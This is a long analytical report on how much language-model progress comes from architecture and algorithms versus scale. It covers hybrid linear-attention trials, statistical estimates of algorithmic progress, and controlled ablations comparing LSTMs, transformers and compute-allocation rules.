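### Chips, software and accumulated tuning

A better design could also lose because existing chips and software suit the transformer. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it fits the available chips and software, whether or not it is the best one. Neural networks themselves lost out this way for a long time. Researchers had most of the main ideas by the end of the 1980s, but large networks became practical only after people started training them on graphics chips designed for video games.

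Sun, who led M2's pretraining, lists the equivalent problems for linear attention. In theory it needs less computation than full attention once a text passes a few thousand tokens, but many linear layers spend so much time moving data in and out of memory that the chip's arithmetic units sit idle. Linear attention is also more sensitive to rounding errors, and it needs new versions of two techniques that make chatbots cheap to run: reusing stored work when a conversation continues, and guessing several tokens ahead before checking them all at once. Sun thinks engineers can solve all of these problems.

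Merrill and colleagues ran into the rounding problem. With the usual software optimizations, their hybrid generated 4,000-token texts about 40% faster than Olmo 3, but its scores dropped sharply. With a key optimization turned off, the scores recovered, but the hybrid became about 30% slower than Olmo 3. They later found that they could keep the optimization by storing the recurrent layers' contents at higher precision. Anyone measuring speed before that fix would have concluded that the hybrid was slower.

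Better code can change a comparison in the same way. *Transformer Based Linear Attention with Optimized GPU Kernel Implementation* (2025) reports training a linear-attention model with 1.4 billion parameters 1.8 times as fast as one with regular attention, on passages of 8,192 tokens. Its code also ran faster than the best earlier implementation of linear attention, a gain that came entirely from programming.

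The effect of tuning is harder to separate from that of the design. Merrill and colleagues put their hybrid through part of the post-training recipe for Olmo 3. Afterward, it scored 4.5 points higher than the transformer on MMLU, but on AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems, it scored 10.2 against the transformer's 20.4. The recipe, which its developers had adjusted for a transformer, may not have suited the hybrid, or the hybrid may be weaker at long reasoning. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a recipe developed with equal care for the hybrid.

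Familiarity also discourages individual researchers from switching to a new architecture. The person who told Darcey that a slightly better design won't displace an entrenched one was working on language models that are easier to interpret. That project used a transformer too, because a new architecture would have taken a lot of work and been less familiar to other researchers.

### The cost of a convincing trial

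Most tests are far too small to settle whether a leading developer should replace the transformer. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compares many mixtures of linear and full attention, but its largest models have 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. Training each of these models took 7.8 × 10^20 FLOP, and training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 12,000 times as much. Even the Olmo test used less than a thirtieth of the compute used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

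Bigger trials are expensive. According to Sun, harder tasks take more compute to produce a statistically clear result, and some problems appear only at full scale. MiniMax, for example, discovered serious rounding errors in linear attention only during the reinforcement learning of a later model, M1. Developers also keep changing their training data, and Sun warns that an experiment run on last month's mixture might produce the opposite result today.

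Developers can avoid paying for pretraining twice by converting a transformer they have already trained. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) studies a method in which they choose how many and which layers will keep full attention, replace the rest with linear attention, and train the model a little more to recover what it lost. But MiniMax's experience with sliding windows suggests that a converted model may do badly because of the conversion, even when the same design would have worked if trained from the start. Conversion also helps only with architectures similar enough to a transformer to reuse its weights.

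### Whether a large gain could go unused

These obstacles can explain why developers ignore a design that is 20% better. They are a much weaker explanation for ignoring one that is ten times better. Suppose a company plans a training run that costs R, and that testing a new design and rebuilding its software would cost S. If the design has a compute-equivalent gain of g, the company would have to spend an extra R(g − 1) to get the same performance from a transformer. If it values the performance at that price, the switch is worth attempting when the probability of success is above

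S / (R(g − 1)).

The table uses invented costs of $1 billion for the run and $400 million for the switch.

| Compute-equivalent gain | Extra cost of matching it with a transformer | Lowest probability that justifies trying |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $200 million | Not worth trying |
| 1.5 | $500 million | 80% |
| 2 | $1 billion | 40% |
| 10 | $9 billion | 4% |

With a gain of 1.5, the company should wait until it is nearly certain that the design will work, or until it can use the design in several runs. With a gain of 10, it should try the design even if it expects to fail. It has more reason to try if it has competitors, because one of them might try first.

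MiniMax's later decisions fit this. In October 2025 it defended full attention in M2, but by May 2026 it was preparing M3 with sparse attention. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) relays the company's claim that at a million tokens the new model reads a prompt 9.7 times as fast and generates text 15.6 times as fast. VentureBeat attributes the change to hardware that can't keep up with full attention, whose computation grows quadratically with the length of the text. The speed figures don't mean that the model learns more from its training. But MiniMax had strong public reasons to stay with full attention and still gave it up within about seven months when the speedup was large enough, and Moonshot switched even for the smaller gains of a hybrid.

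The transformer's entrenchment could still keep developers from discovering a large gain that appears only at a scale nobody has tried. Suppose a design equals the transformer at 10^21 FLOP but has a tenfold gain at 10^25. If the gain grows as a power of compute, it rises by a factor of 10^(1/4), or about 1.8, each time the budget grows tenfold. A test at 10^23 FLOP, smaller than the Olmo one, would already show a gain of 3.2, and developers would notice. They would miss the design only if it started out worse than the transformer. Suppose its gain at 10^21 FLOP is 0.3, meaning that it needs over three times as much compute as a transformer. It would then match the transformer at about 10^23 and reach a gain of 3 at 10^25, but a university group would have abandoned it long before then. No rival in the tests above had a loss that clearly fell faster with compute than the transformer's, but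 researchers choose which designs to test at scale partly by how well they do when small.

A large gain could also go unused because nobody has thought of the design, which is closer to what Jones fears. In the talk VentureBeat covered, he compared AI research to a search algorithm that keeps refining its best answer so far and rarely tries different ones. He recalled that researchers were endlessly adjusting recurrent networks just before the transformer made most of that work irrelevant, and he worries that transformer researchers are now in the same position.

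The history Jones describes is only partly a warning. Some of the adjusting that he considers wasted led to the transformer, because attention began as an addition to recurrent networks. The transformer also displaced the entrenched LSTM within a few years, although far less money and software depended on the LSTM in 2017 than depend on the transformer now. But Jones is right that the large tests are narrow, since the hybrids and the xLSTM all keep the transformer's two alternating steps and replace only attention.

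Jones's own example of a bolder idea is Sakana AI's "continuous thought machine", which adds a kind of synchronization found in the brain to a neural network. The employee who proposed it thought previous employers would have told him not to waste his time, but Jones gave him a week to explore it. The project later earned a spotlight at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. That is a good sign for how Sakana AI runs its research, but a spotlight reflects reviewers' judgment, and measuring a gain would require a matched test against a transformer.

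## Statistical estimates that separate algorithms from scale

Statistical studies of past models suggest that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, but their margins of error are very wide, and they don't establish how much of the fall comes from better architectures. Researchers collect the scores of existing models rather than training new ones, together with each model's size, training data and release date. They then fit a formula that divides the improvement between scale and the passage of time. This lets them cover more than a decade of progress, whereas a matched test of a hybrid and a transformer covers a single design choice, but nobody chose the models to make the comparison fair.

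### Adding time to a scaling law

The usual starting point is the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They gathered results for over 400 language models and kept the 231 for which they knew the size, the amount of training data, the date and the score. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and the scores measure how well each one predicts text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. They took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and let both penalties shrink over time:

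L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀)).

Y is the model's date in years and Y₀ is a reference year. If a and b were both zero, a model from 2023 would predict text no better than one from 2013 with the same number of parameters and the same amount of data. If they are positive, the newer model performs as though it had more of both than it really has. (In the main version of the fit E is zero, because the data were too noisy to estimate it.)

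The effective number of parameters then grows at a rate of a/α per year, and the effective amount of data at b/β. Since compute is about 6ND, the two rates add up. With the study's central estimates, the sum is

0.004/0.068 + 0.036/0.040 ≈ 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96.

Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, each year, and doubles every 8.7 months. The reported median doubling time, from refitting the formula to many resampled versions of the data, is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The median is equivalent to a factor of 2.7 per year, which people usually round to 3.

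Only the combined effect of a and b is statistically distinguishable from zero, not either one alone, so the apparent result that nearly all the progress came from using data better is uncertain. Anson Ho, who led the study, writes in Epoch AI's newsletter that after small changes to the fitting procedure, most of the progress sometimes appeared to come from using parameters better instead. The overall rate is more stable. When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten best of about 90 versions of the formula, the median was 7.8 months, though the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months.

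They also estimated the gain from the last breakthrough, the transformer. Their data include 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent ones. Adding a term for transformers to the formula gives a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Even the low end is well above the gains of 1.5 to 2 in the Olmo test of a hybrid. The estimate might be higher on long texts, where transformers have a greater advantage. It also assumes that the gain hardly changes with the amount of compute, an assumption that controlled experiments call into question.

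At an average of 2.7 times a year, the field gains a factor of 7.2 every two years, about as much as it gained from the transformer.

The same data offer some evidence that the easy improvements didn't run out after the transformer. Ho and colleagues split the data at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and compared the rates of progress before and after each split. Progress was faster afterwards in every case, although the difference was large only for the 2017 split. However, the test could easily miss a modest slowdown, and it can't separate better designs from better data. It also provides no evidence about the years since 2023.

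### Dividing the credit

The share of a particular improvement that came from algorithms depends on how much compute grew as well as on the rate of algorithmic progress. Algorithms and compute also interact, since a better method may help more in a larger model. Ho and colleagues divided the credit using Shapley values, a technique from game theory for sharing a joint result among the people who produced it.

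Suppose extra compute alone would raise a model's score by 6 points, better algorithms alone by 2, and both together by 10. The remaining 2 points appear only when the two are combined. The Shapley method adds the two causes in every possible order and averages what each contributes. Compute adds 6 points if it comes first and 10 − 2 = 8 if it comes second, for an average of 7. Algorithms add 2 points if they come first and 10 − 6 = 4 if they come second, for an average of 3. Compute therefore gets 70% of the credit.

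The table shows this method's estimates for several pairs of models. Scale here means more parameters and more data, and software means more efficient use of them.

| From | To | Scale | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| LSTM (2016) | Transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |
| Transformer (2018) | Gopher (2021) | 87% | 13% |

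Ho and colleagues estimate that scale accounts for 60–95% of progress, with the share rising over time. They think growth in compute spending is a more likely reason for the rise than a shortage of new ideas, since the rate of software progress did not fall. Even if software improves steadily, its share of progress shrinks when compute grows quickly enough. By their calculation, better software did as much between 2014 and 2023 as multiplying compute by 22,000, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. However, no model in their data shows a software gain of even 10,000-fold.

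The second row covers the move from LSTMs to transformers and attributes only 21% of the improvement to software. This figure doesn't measure the transformer's contribution, because the formula behind the table includes a model's date but not its architecture. The formula therefore assigns any two-year period two years of average progress, whether or not that period contained a breakthrough.

The method came from research on image recognition. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* applied it to a hundred vision models and found that better algorithms contributed as much as doubling compute every nine months, with an interval from 4 to 25 months.

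### Compute and date rise together

The main difficulty for all such studies is that newer models are usually also larger. If compute had grown by exactly the same factor every year, a model's date would determine its compute, and any split of the credit between the two would fit the data equally well. The correlation in the real data is weaker than that, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it makes the effects of algorithms and scale hard to separate.

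Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to solve this by measuring the effect of compute separately. They first combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. Each benchmark also has a difficulty on that scale, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score about 50%. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. They then wrote

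capability = k × ln(F) + q,

where F is training compute, k is the effect of compute and q is the quality of the software. They estimated k by comparing models within three families from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The models in a family differ in size but share the same training recipe, so differences between them should be due to compute. The average k was 0.168. With that value, q rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, and so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

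The weak point is that the estimate of compute's contribution rests on only twelve models, four from each family. Suppose the leading models' compute grows 4.5-fold a year, which adds 1.5 to ln(F). Their capability has been rising by about 0.55 units a year. If k is 0.20, as in Llama 2, compute accounts for 0.30 units of this rise and software for the other 0.25, which implies a yearly software gain of e^(0.25/0.20), or 3.5-fold. If k is 0.12, as in Llama 3.1, compute accounts for only 0.18 units, and the software gain is about 22-fold. The published results differ almost as much, at 4-fold for Llama 2 and 20-fold for Llama 3.1. Ho, Denain and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 is so different and are suspicious of it, but they found no strong reason to leave it out.

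Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, judged by how long the task takes a person. Both time horizons and compute grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. They assume that investment in compute also leads to better algorithms, and they derive from this that time horizons must grow in proportion to compute. If they are right, dividing progress into algorithms and scale is somewhat misleading, because a slowdown in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. Using OpenAI's projection of its compute, they forecast that models will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests.

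Aaron Scher used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. He took models from 2023 to 2025, found those that reached a given capability with the least compute for their time, and fitted a line through them. He estimated that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, including gains from post-training. He calls this catch-up progress because it measures how much less compute a developer needs to match a level others have already reached. The estimate may not apply to frontier developers, who have no stronger model to learn from.

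Trend lines fitted to a few models can also give absurd results. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, compute efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

The table lists the main estimates of the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls in one year. The figures for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* include results from two alternative methods, and the last row is Anson Ho's personal guess from early 2026.

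| Estimate | Central value | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining only | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%, with updated data) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, using Llama families | 6× | 1–50× (across families) |
| The same study, ordinary regression | 20× | 7–40× (95%) |
| The same study, direct comparison of models | 10× | 2–400× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× | 2–40× (95%) |
| Scher's overall judgment | 20× | 2–200× (80%) |
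| Anson Ho's guess, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

A gain of tenfold a year lies within every interval, and threefold lies within all but one. But the seven estimates are not independent, since Anson Ho contributed to five of them, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still thinks that several-fold a year is a fair description, partly because different methods all point to rapid progress.

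He also offers a check that needs little statistics. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU. A comparison with the scores of other GPT models suggests that software improved by a factor of 2 to 5 per year between the two releases. This check uses only one benchmark, but it makes a rate of improvement close to zero hard to believe.

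### Differences between developers

Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this assumption can bias the result in either direction, depending on which developers train the largest models.

Suppose two companies release models in the same year. One trains on ten times as much text as the other, and its loss is 10% lower. Half of the difference is due to the extra text and half to better methods. The formula has no term for differences between companies, so it attributes the whole 10% to the extra text, which makes the effect of scale look twice as large as it is. Each year's improvement then looks equivalent to a smaller increase in scale, so the study underestimates software progress.

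The estimate is instead too high if companies with better methods use less data. Whitfill thinks this is possible because a company that can already win with a modest amount of data has little reason to collect more. In his simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when companies with better methods used more data (a correlation of 0.5), and as 93% when they used less (a correlation of −0.5). He warns that these figures depend heavily on how much he assumed companies differ.

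He also found a hint that the real bias might be towards overestimating progress. In controlled experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, β, the exponent that describes how loss falls with more data, is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimated it at 0.04. They divide by β to calculate the rate of progress, so if their estimate is nine times too low, their rate is nine times too fast, and compute requirements halve about every six years instead of every eight months.

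That seems too pessimistic. Whitfill calls the argument a first pass and says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Kaplan and colleagues also kept the algorithm fixed in their experiments, and they found that loss falls with roughly the twentieth root of compute, almost exactly as the fit by Ho and colleagues implies. Ho and colleagues suggest that their fit differs from later experiments because most of their models fall in a range of compute where the competing scaling laws have similar slopes. The bias could still be serious, but the gap between 0.37 and 0.04 is a poor measure of its size.

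Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, allowed for differences between developers directly. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted

ln(s/(1 − s)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder,

where s is the score after a correction for guessing and C is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score. Ten times as much compute raises it by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50% to 69%. The period term is the same for every model released at about the same time, so it measures progress that all developers share. The developer term measures lasting differences between companies, and the remainder covers whatever is particular to one model.

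Developers differed widely in how efficiently they used compute. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient and Microsoft 60 times, perhaps because of the synthetic text in Microsoft's training data. Even within one company, after adjusting for date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. If differences this large are real, studies that assume software is equally efficient everywhere can't be very precise.

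Shared progress amounted to a factor of 7.5 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. That is about 3.5-fold a year, measured between the periods' midpoints, in line with the lower estimates in the table. But a yearly rate hides how uneven the estimates are. The estimate for the middle period was already 7.8, so the regression finds no shared progress between the middle and last periods. For the 122 models from major developers, the total gain is a factor of only 2.2, and the data are also consistent with no gain.

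#### How much compute explains at the frontier

The study's best-known result is that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. This figure is too narrow to strongly support the view that new designs have mattered little in recent years. Mertens and colleagues took the leading model in a period, added up the regression terms that produce its score, and calculated compute's share of the total, which was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% remains unexplained by compute, date or developer.

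Mertens and colleagues also broke down the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, which raised the log-odds by 2.5. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the companies 0.3, while the two models' individual peculiarities subtracted 1.3. The last number is suspicious because it would mean that GPT-4.5 was about 44 times less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's. That may be partly true, but an overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute would produce the same number. OpenAI hasn't published the compute figure, so the researchers relied on an outside estimate, which they describe as highly uncertain.

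When they left out models with such estimates, DeepSeek-V3 became the best model in the last period. Compute still made the largest contribution, 1.5 against 0.7 for shared progress. But they put DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 18 times the 3.3 × 10^24 calculated from the 37 billion parameters it uses per token. They seem to have used all 671 billion parameters in the calculation. With the smaller figure and the same regression, the contribution of compute falls to about 0.5, less than that of shared progress.

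This error matters because it credits scale with a saving that came from the architecture. A mixture of experts saves compute by leaving some parameters idle, so a study that counts those parameters overstates how much compute the model used. The same problem may affect other models in the data, and correcting all of them would change the regression too. Compute has been important at the frontier, but the 80–90% figure is not reliable evidence that architecture was unimportant.

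The study also excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. When Mertens and colleagues included the few they had, they found that progress at the frontier depended less on scale.

Software clearly mattered below the frontier. The compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold over the period among major developers, and about 8,000-fold if we include small developers. Shared progress and company-specific methods contributed about equally to the 50-fold fall.

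### Benchmarks and what they reward

Estimates of progress also depend on how researchers measure capability. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that the same models can improve at different rates on different benchmarks, and that some advances, such as longer context windows, don't show up in the usual metric.

Developers can also train specifically for the benchmarks, for example by writing thousands of practice problems in the style of a math test. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one reader replied to Scher's post that his figure was too high because newer models are more likely to have been tuned for tests and more of the questions have leaked into training data. Anson Ho would lower his estimate only slightly for this, because newer models also do better on tasks that nobody targeted. He admits that he can't be more precise.

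The 2024 estimate is less exposed to this problem because its scores measure how well models predict ordinary text, which is harder to target. But how well a model predicts Wikipedia articles is weak evidence of whether it can write a program or solve an equation. Those abilities are closer to what people want to know about, and they are where recent models have improved most.

### Similar halving times for different things

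Three well-known estimates of algorithmic progress are similar, but Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the agreement is a coincidence, because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues found that compute requirements halve every 8 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, which is a halving every 6 months. *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, found a threefold yearly gain, or a halving every 7½ months.

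The first estimate is about the compute needed to train a model to predict text equally well. Byrnes thinks much of the apparent progress in reducing this compute comes from using a few old improvements at larger scale.

Amodei's figure is also about training, but it covers a wide range of improvements, including ways of running a model more efficiently on its chips. Byrnes suspects that this leads to double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the rate drops to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. An analyst who calls this recovery a 1.5-fold gain from better algorithms, but also estimates the company's compute from its number of chips assuming 60% throughout, counts the same gain twice.

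The third figure measures the decline in the cost of running a model rather than training it. Byrnes attributes most of this decline to distillation, in which developers use better large models to train better small ones. Prices could keep falling this way for years with no change in architecture.

Byrnes's own estimate for architectures, optimizers and similar methods is far lower. He thinks that, apart from the transformer itself and a correction to the balance between model size and data, they have improved training efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. He puts methods for handling long texts in a separate category that he can't quantify. He says he has no experience training language models and wrote the post quickly, and he raised his estimate from a factor of 3–5 to 10 after readers objected to the first version. The number is therefore a rough judgment,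 but his distinctions between types of improvement don't depend on its exact value.

Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after $73 of training, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months, which looks like another confirmation. He suggests how the total drop might break down.

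| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better architecture and training methods | 5 |
| Engineering for particular chips | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |
| Total | 600 |

These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, so they show only that Byrnes's account is possible. But the hardware factor has nothing to do with software, and without it the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or a little under twofold a year. If Byrnes is right about the other factors, architecture and training methods together contribute a gain of about 26% a year.

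### The millionfold puzzle

The higher estimates give strange results when compounded over several years. Epoch AI notes that if software had become ten times as efficient each year, it would have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The table shows the total gain over six years at different rates, and how much compute GPT-2's recipe would need at each rate to match DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

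| Yearly gain | Gain over six years | Compute needed with GPT-2's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 64 | 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 3× | 729 | 2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 10× | 1 million | 3 × 10^30 FLOP |
| 50× | 16 billion | 5 × 10^34 FLOP |

The first and last rows use the two ends of Anson Ho's 80% interval for the yearly rate, and their totals differ by a factor of 240 million.

A millionfold gain is hard to reconcile with how little the design changed. It would take about twenty doublings, each matching the best result in the Olmo test of a hybrid, and the gains would have to multiply without overlapping. If Byrnes is roughly right that architecture and training methods contributed a factor of 10, something else must account for the remaining factor of 100,000.

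Part of the explanation may be that ten times a year is too high for the whole period. Anson Ho's guess is about current progress, including post-training, and he thinks progress may have sped up recently. At three times a year the gap is much smaller, though a 729-fold gain is still a lot for the visible changes in design to explain. His two other explanations are better training data and improvements that become more valuable as compute grows. He expects both to be important but isn't convinced that either fully explains the gap.

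## Controlled experiments on architecture and optimizers

Controlled experiments suggest that each of the familiar improvements to the transformer since 2017 cuts training compute by less than half. The largest gains seem to have come from two changes whose benefits grow with the training budget. That would help explain how software became thousands of times as efficient while the basic design changed so little. But researchers can usually afford such experiments only with small models, so they have to estimate the effects at commercial scale.

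### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated from released models. They compared newer and older versions of individual parts of a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. For each version, they tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

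| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, the standard optimizer, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position codes instead of sines and cosines | 1.44 |
| Gated feed-forward layer instead of a smooth curve | 1.17 |
| Root-mean-square normalization instead of the older kind | 1.09 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05 |

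These gains also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with the older activation, normalization, position codes and learning-rate schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but they measured 1.33 times. For the full change from an LSTM to the modern transformer, multiplying gives 21.7 times, and they measured 7.9. Testing an old part in a modern design can overstate the value of the newer part, because the old part may perform worse there than it did in its original design.

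The size of the overlap depends on the method. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from lines fitted through many runs. Individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9, so the post-2017 parts overlap much less, but the overlap for the whole move from the LSTM is even larger. In both cases, multiplying the separate gains overstates the total, which makes it harder to explain a millionfold gain as a long series of doublings.

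A loss of 5.3 is also very high. It corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 0.5%, so none of these models could write a coherent paragraph. At this loss, Gundlach and colleagues can explain a total gain of only about 76 times, which they get by multiplying the measured 7.9 by rough estimates from other papers of 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. That leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

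### A gap that widens with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 20.5 million parameters for the LSTM and 29 million for the transformer. They fitted the reducible loss as kC^(−γ), where C is compute. They found that γ was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Moving from the LSTM to the transformer made loss fall much faster with compute, while the transformer's newer parts hardly changed that rate.

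The transformer's gain over the LSTM grows with the compute budget because their exponents γ differ. The gain is proportional to C^(γ_T/γ_L − 1), where C is the transformer's compute and the subscripts T and L stand for transformer and LSTM. The power γ_T/γ_L − 1 is 0.33 for the retro transformer and 0.39 for the modern one. The table gives the gain at several budgets.

| Point of comparison | Extra compute the LSTM needs |
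|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 (about 10^15 FLOP for the transformer) | 7.9 times |
| Loss of 4.4 | 29 times |
| Budget of a typical notable model in 2017 | 77 times |
| The same in 2023 (1.3 × 10^22 FLOP) | About 1,300 times |

Ho and colleagues estimated a single figure of 7.2 for the transformer, which is close to the first of these and far below the others.

The figures for 2017 and 2023 are extrapolations. By the 6ND rule, the largest transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 budget is some 65,000 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues cite some support for the widening gap, a study of speech models that also found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs, but they also cite studies in which the exponent hardly changed between architectures. Their figure of 77 may be too high, because an earlier estimate put the transformer's gain at 20–50 at around 10^19 FLOP,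 a larger budget than was typical in 2017.

The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. It had a single layer, because a second one made the results worse at these sizes. Based on the vocabulary and width that Gundlach and colleagues give, about 94% of the largest LSTM's parameters were in its token embedding table, leaving about 1.2 million to process the text. The largest transformer had over 16 million outside its table. Enlarging an LSTM mostly through its embedding table may not show how a large, deep LSTM would scale. During training, the LSTM also learned only from connections up to 32 tokens back. However, the passages were just 128 tokens long, which probably favored the LSTM, because transformers gain most on long texts.

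The gap is between transformers and an old kind of recurrent network, the LSTM. Beck and colleagues found that the xLSTM, a modern relative of the LSTM, predicts text at least as well as a transformer for the same compute. A successor that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM would need an exponent of about 0.12 or 0.13 on the scale used here. Merrill and colleagues tested hybrids and found no exponent clearly different from the transformer's.

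A small test might be enough to reveal such a successor, unless it was worse than the transformer at small scale. The transformer was already about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, which a modern AI chip can perform in seconds.

### From Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's

The other scale-dependent change was in how to use extra compute. Kaplan advised using most of it to add parameters, while the Chinchilla approach is to increase parameters and training text in equal proportion. Switching to the Chinchilla approach doesn't require changing the network's architecture or optimizer.

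Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain instead of measuring it. They wrote Kaplan's advice as

N = 3.6 × 10^(−6) × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27,

put these values into the loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted, and worked out how little compute could reach the same loss with the best split. The table applies their equations to four budgets.

| Compute | Kaplan's split | Best split under the formula | Gain |
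|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOP | 270 million parameters, 6.2 billion tokens | 230 million, 7.3 billion | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion, 12 billion | 640 million, 26 billion | 1.2 |
| 10^22 | 41 billion, 40 billion | 5.2 billion, 320 billion | 3.4 |
| 10^24 | 1.2 trillion, 140 billion | 41 billion, 4.0 trillion | 18 |

At 10^19 FLOP the two recommendations nearly agree, so a researcher with a small budget would have seen no reason to choose between them. Kaplan's advice leads to worse results only in large runs. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of his models and partly to the way he counted parameters and warmed up the learning rate. His conclusion from small experiments misled people at large scale, which is a reason to be cautious about the LSTM extrapolation too.

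These equations give a gain of 3.7 at the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but that figure depends on constants that Besiroglu and colleagues found to be biased. With the C4 constants from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, the gain falls to about 2.3.

Developers also didn't follow Kaplan's advice exactly. His formula gives about 720 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget, but Gopher had 280 billion. Under the C4 constants, Gopher used about twice as much compute as it needed, while a model that followed the formula would have used about six times as much as it needed. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models nobody knows which recipe the developers used.

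### The reconstructed gain

Putting the pieces together for 2023 budgets, Gundlach and colleagues reach a total gain of about 3,360 over an LSTM:

- 352 from replacing the LSTM with a transformer that follows Kaplan's split
- 3.7 from correcting the split
- 2.6 from everything else they include

The 2.6 is roughly their estimate of 2 for mixture of experts multiplied by the 1.33 they measured for newer parts. Because these factors multiply, their shares of the total have to be calculated with logarithms. The natural logarithm is 5.86 for 352, 1.31 for 3.7, and 8.12 for 3,360, so the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain, with the transformer alone accounting for 72%.

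The total is only 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 they set out to explain, and it implies that efficiency grew 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. But this near agreement is weak support for either number. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP as measured, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, which is wide enough to include 22,000. When they kept the fitted coefficients instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. This second range overstates the uncertainty, because changing the slope this way also contradicts losses they had measured.

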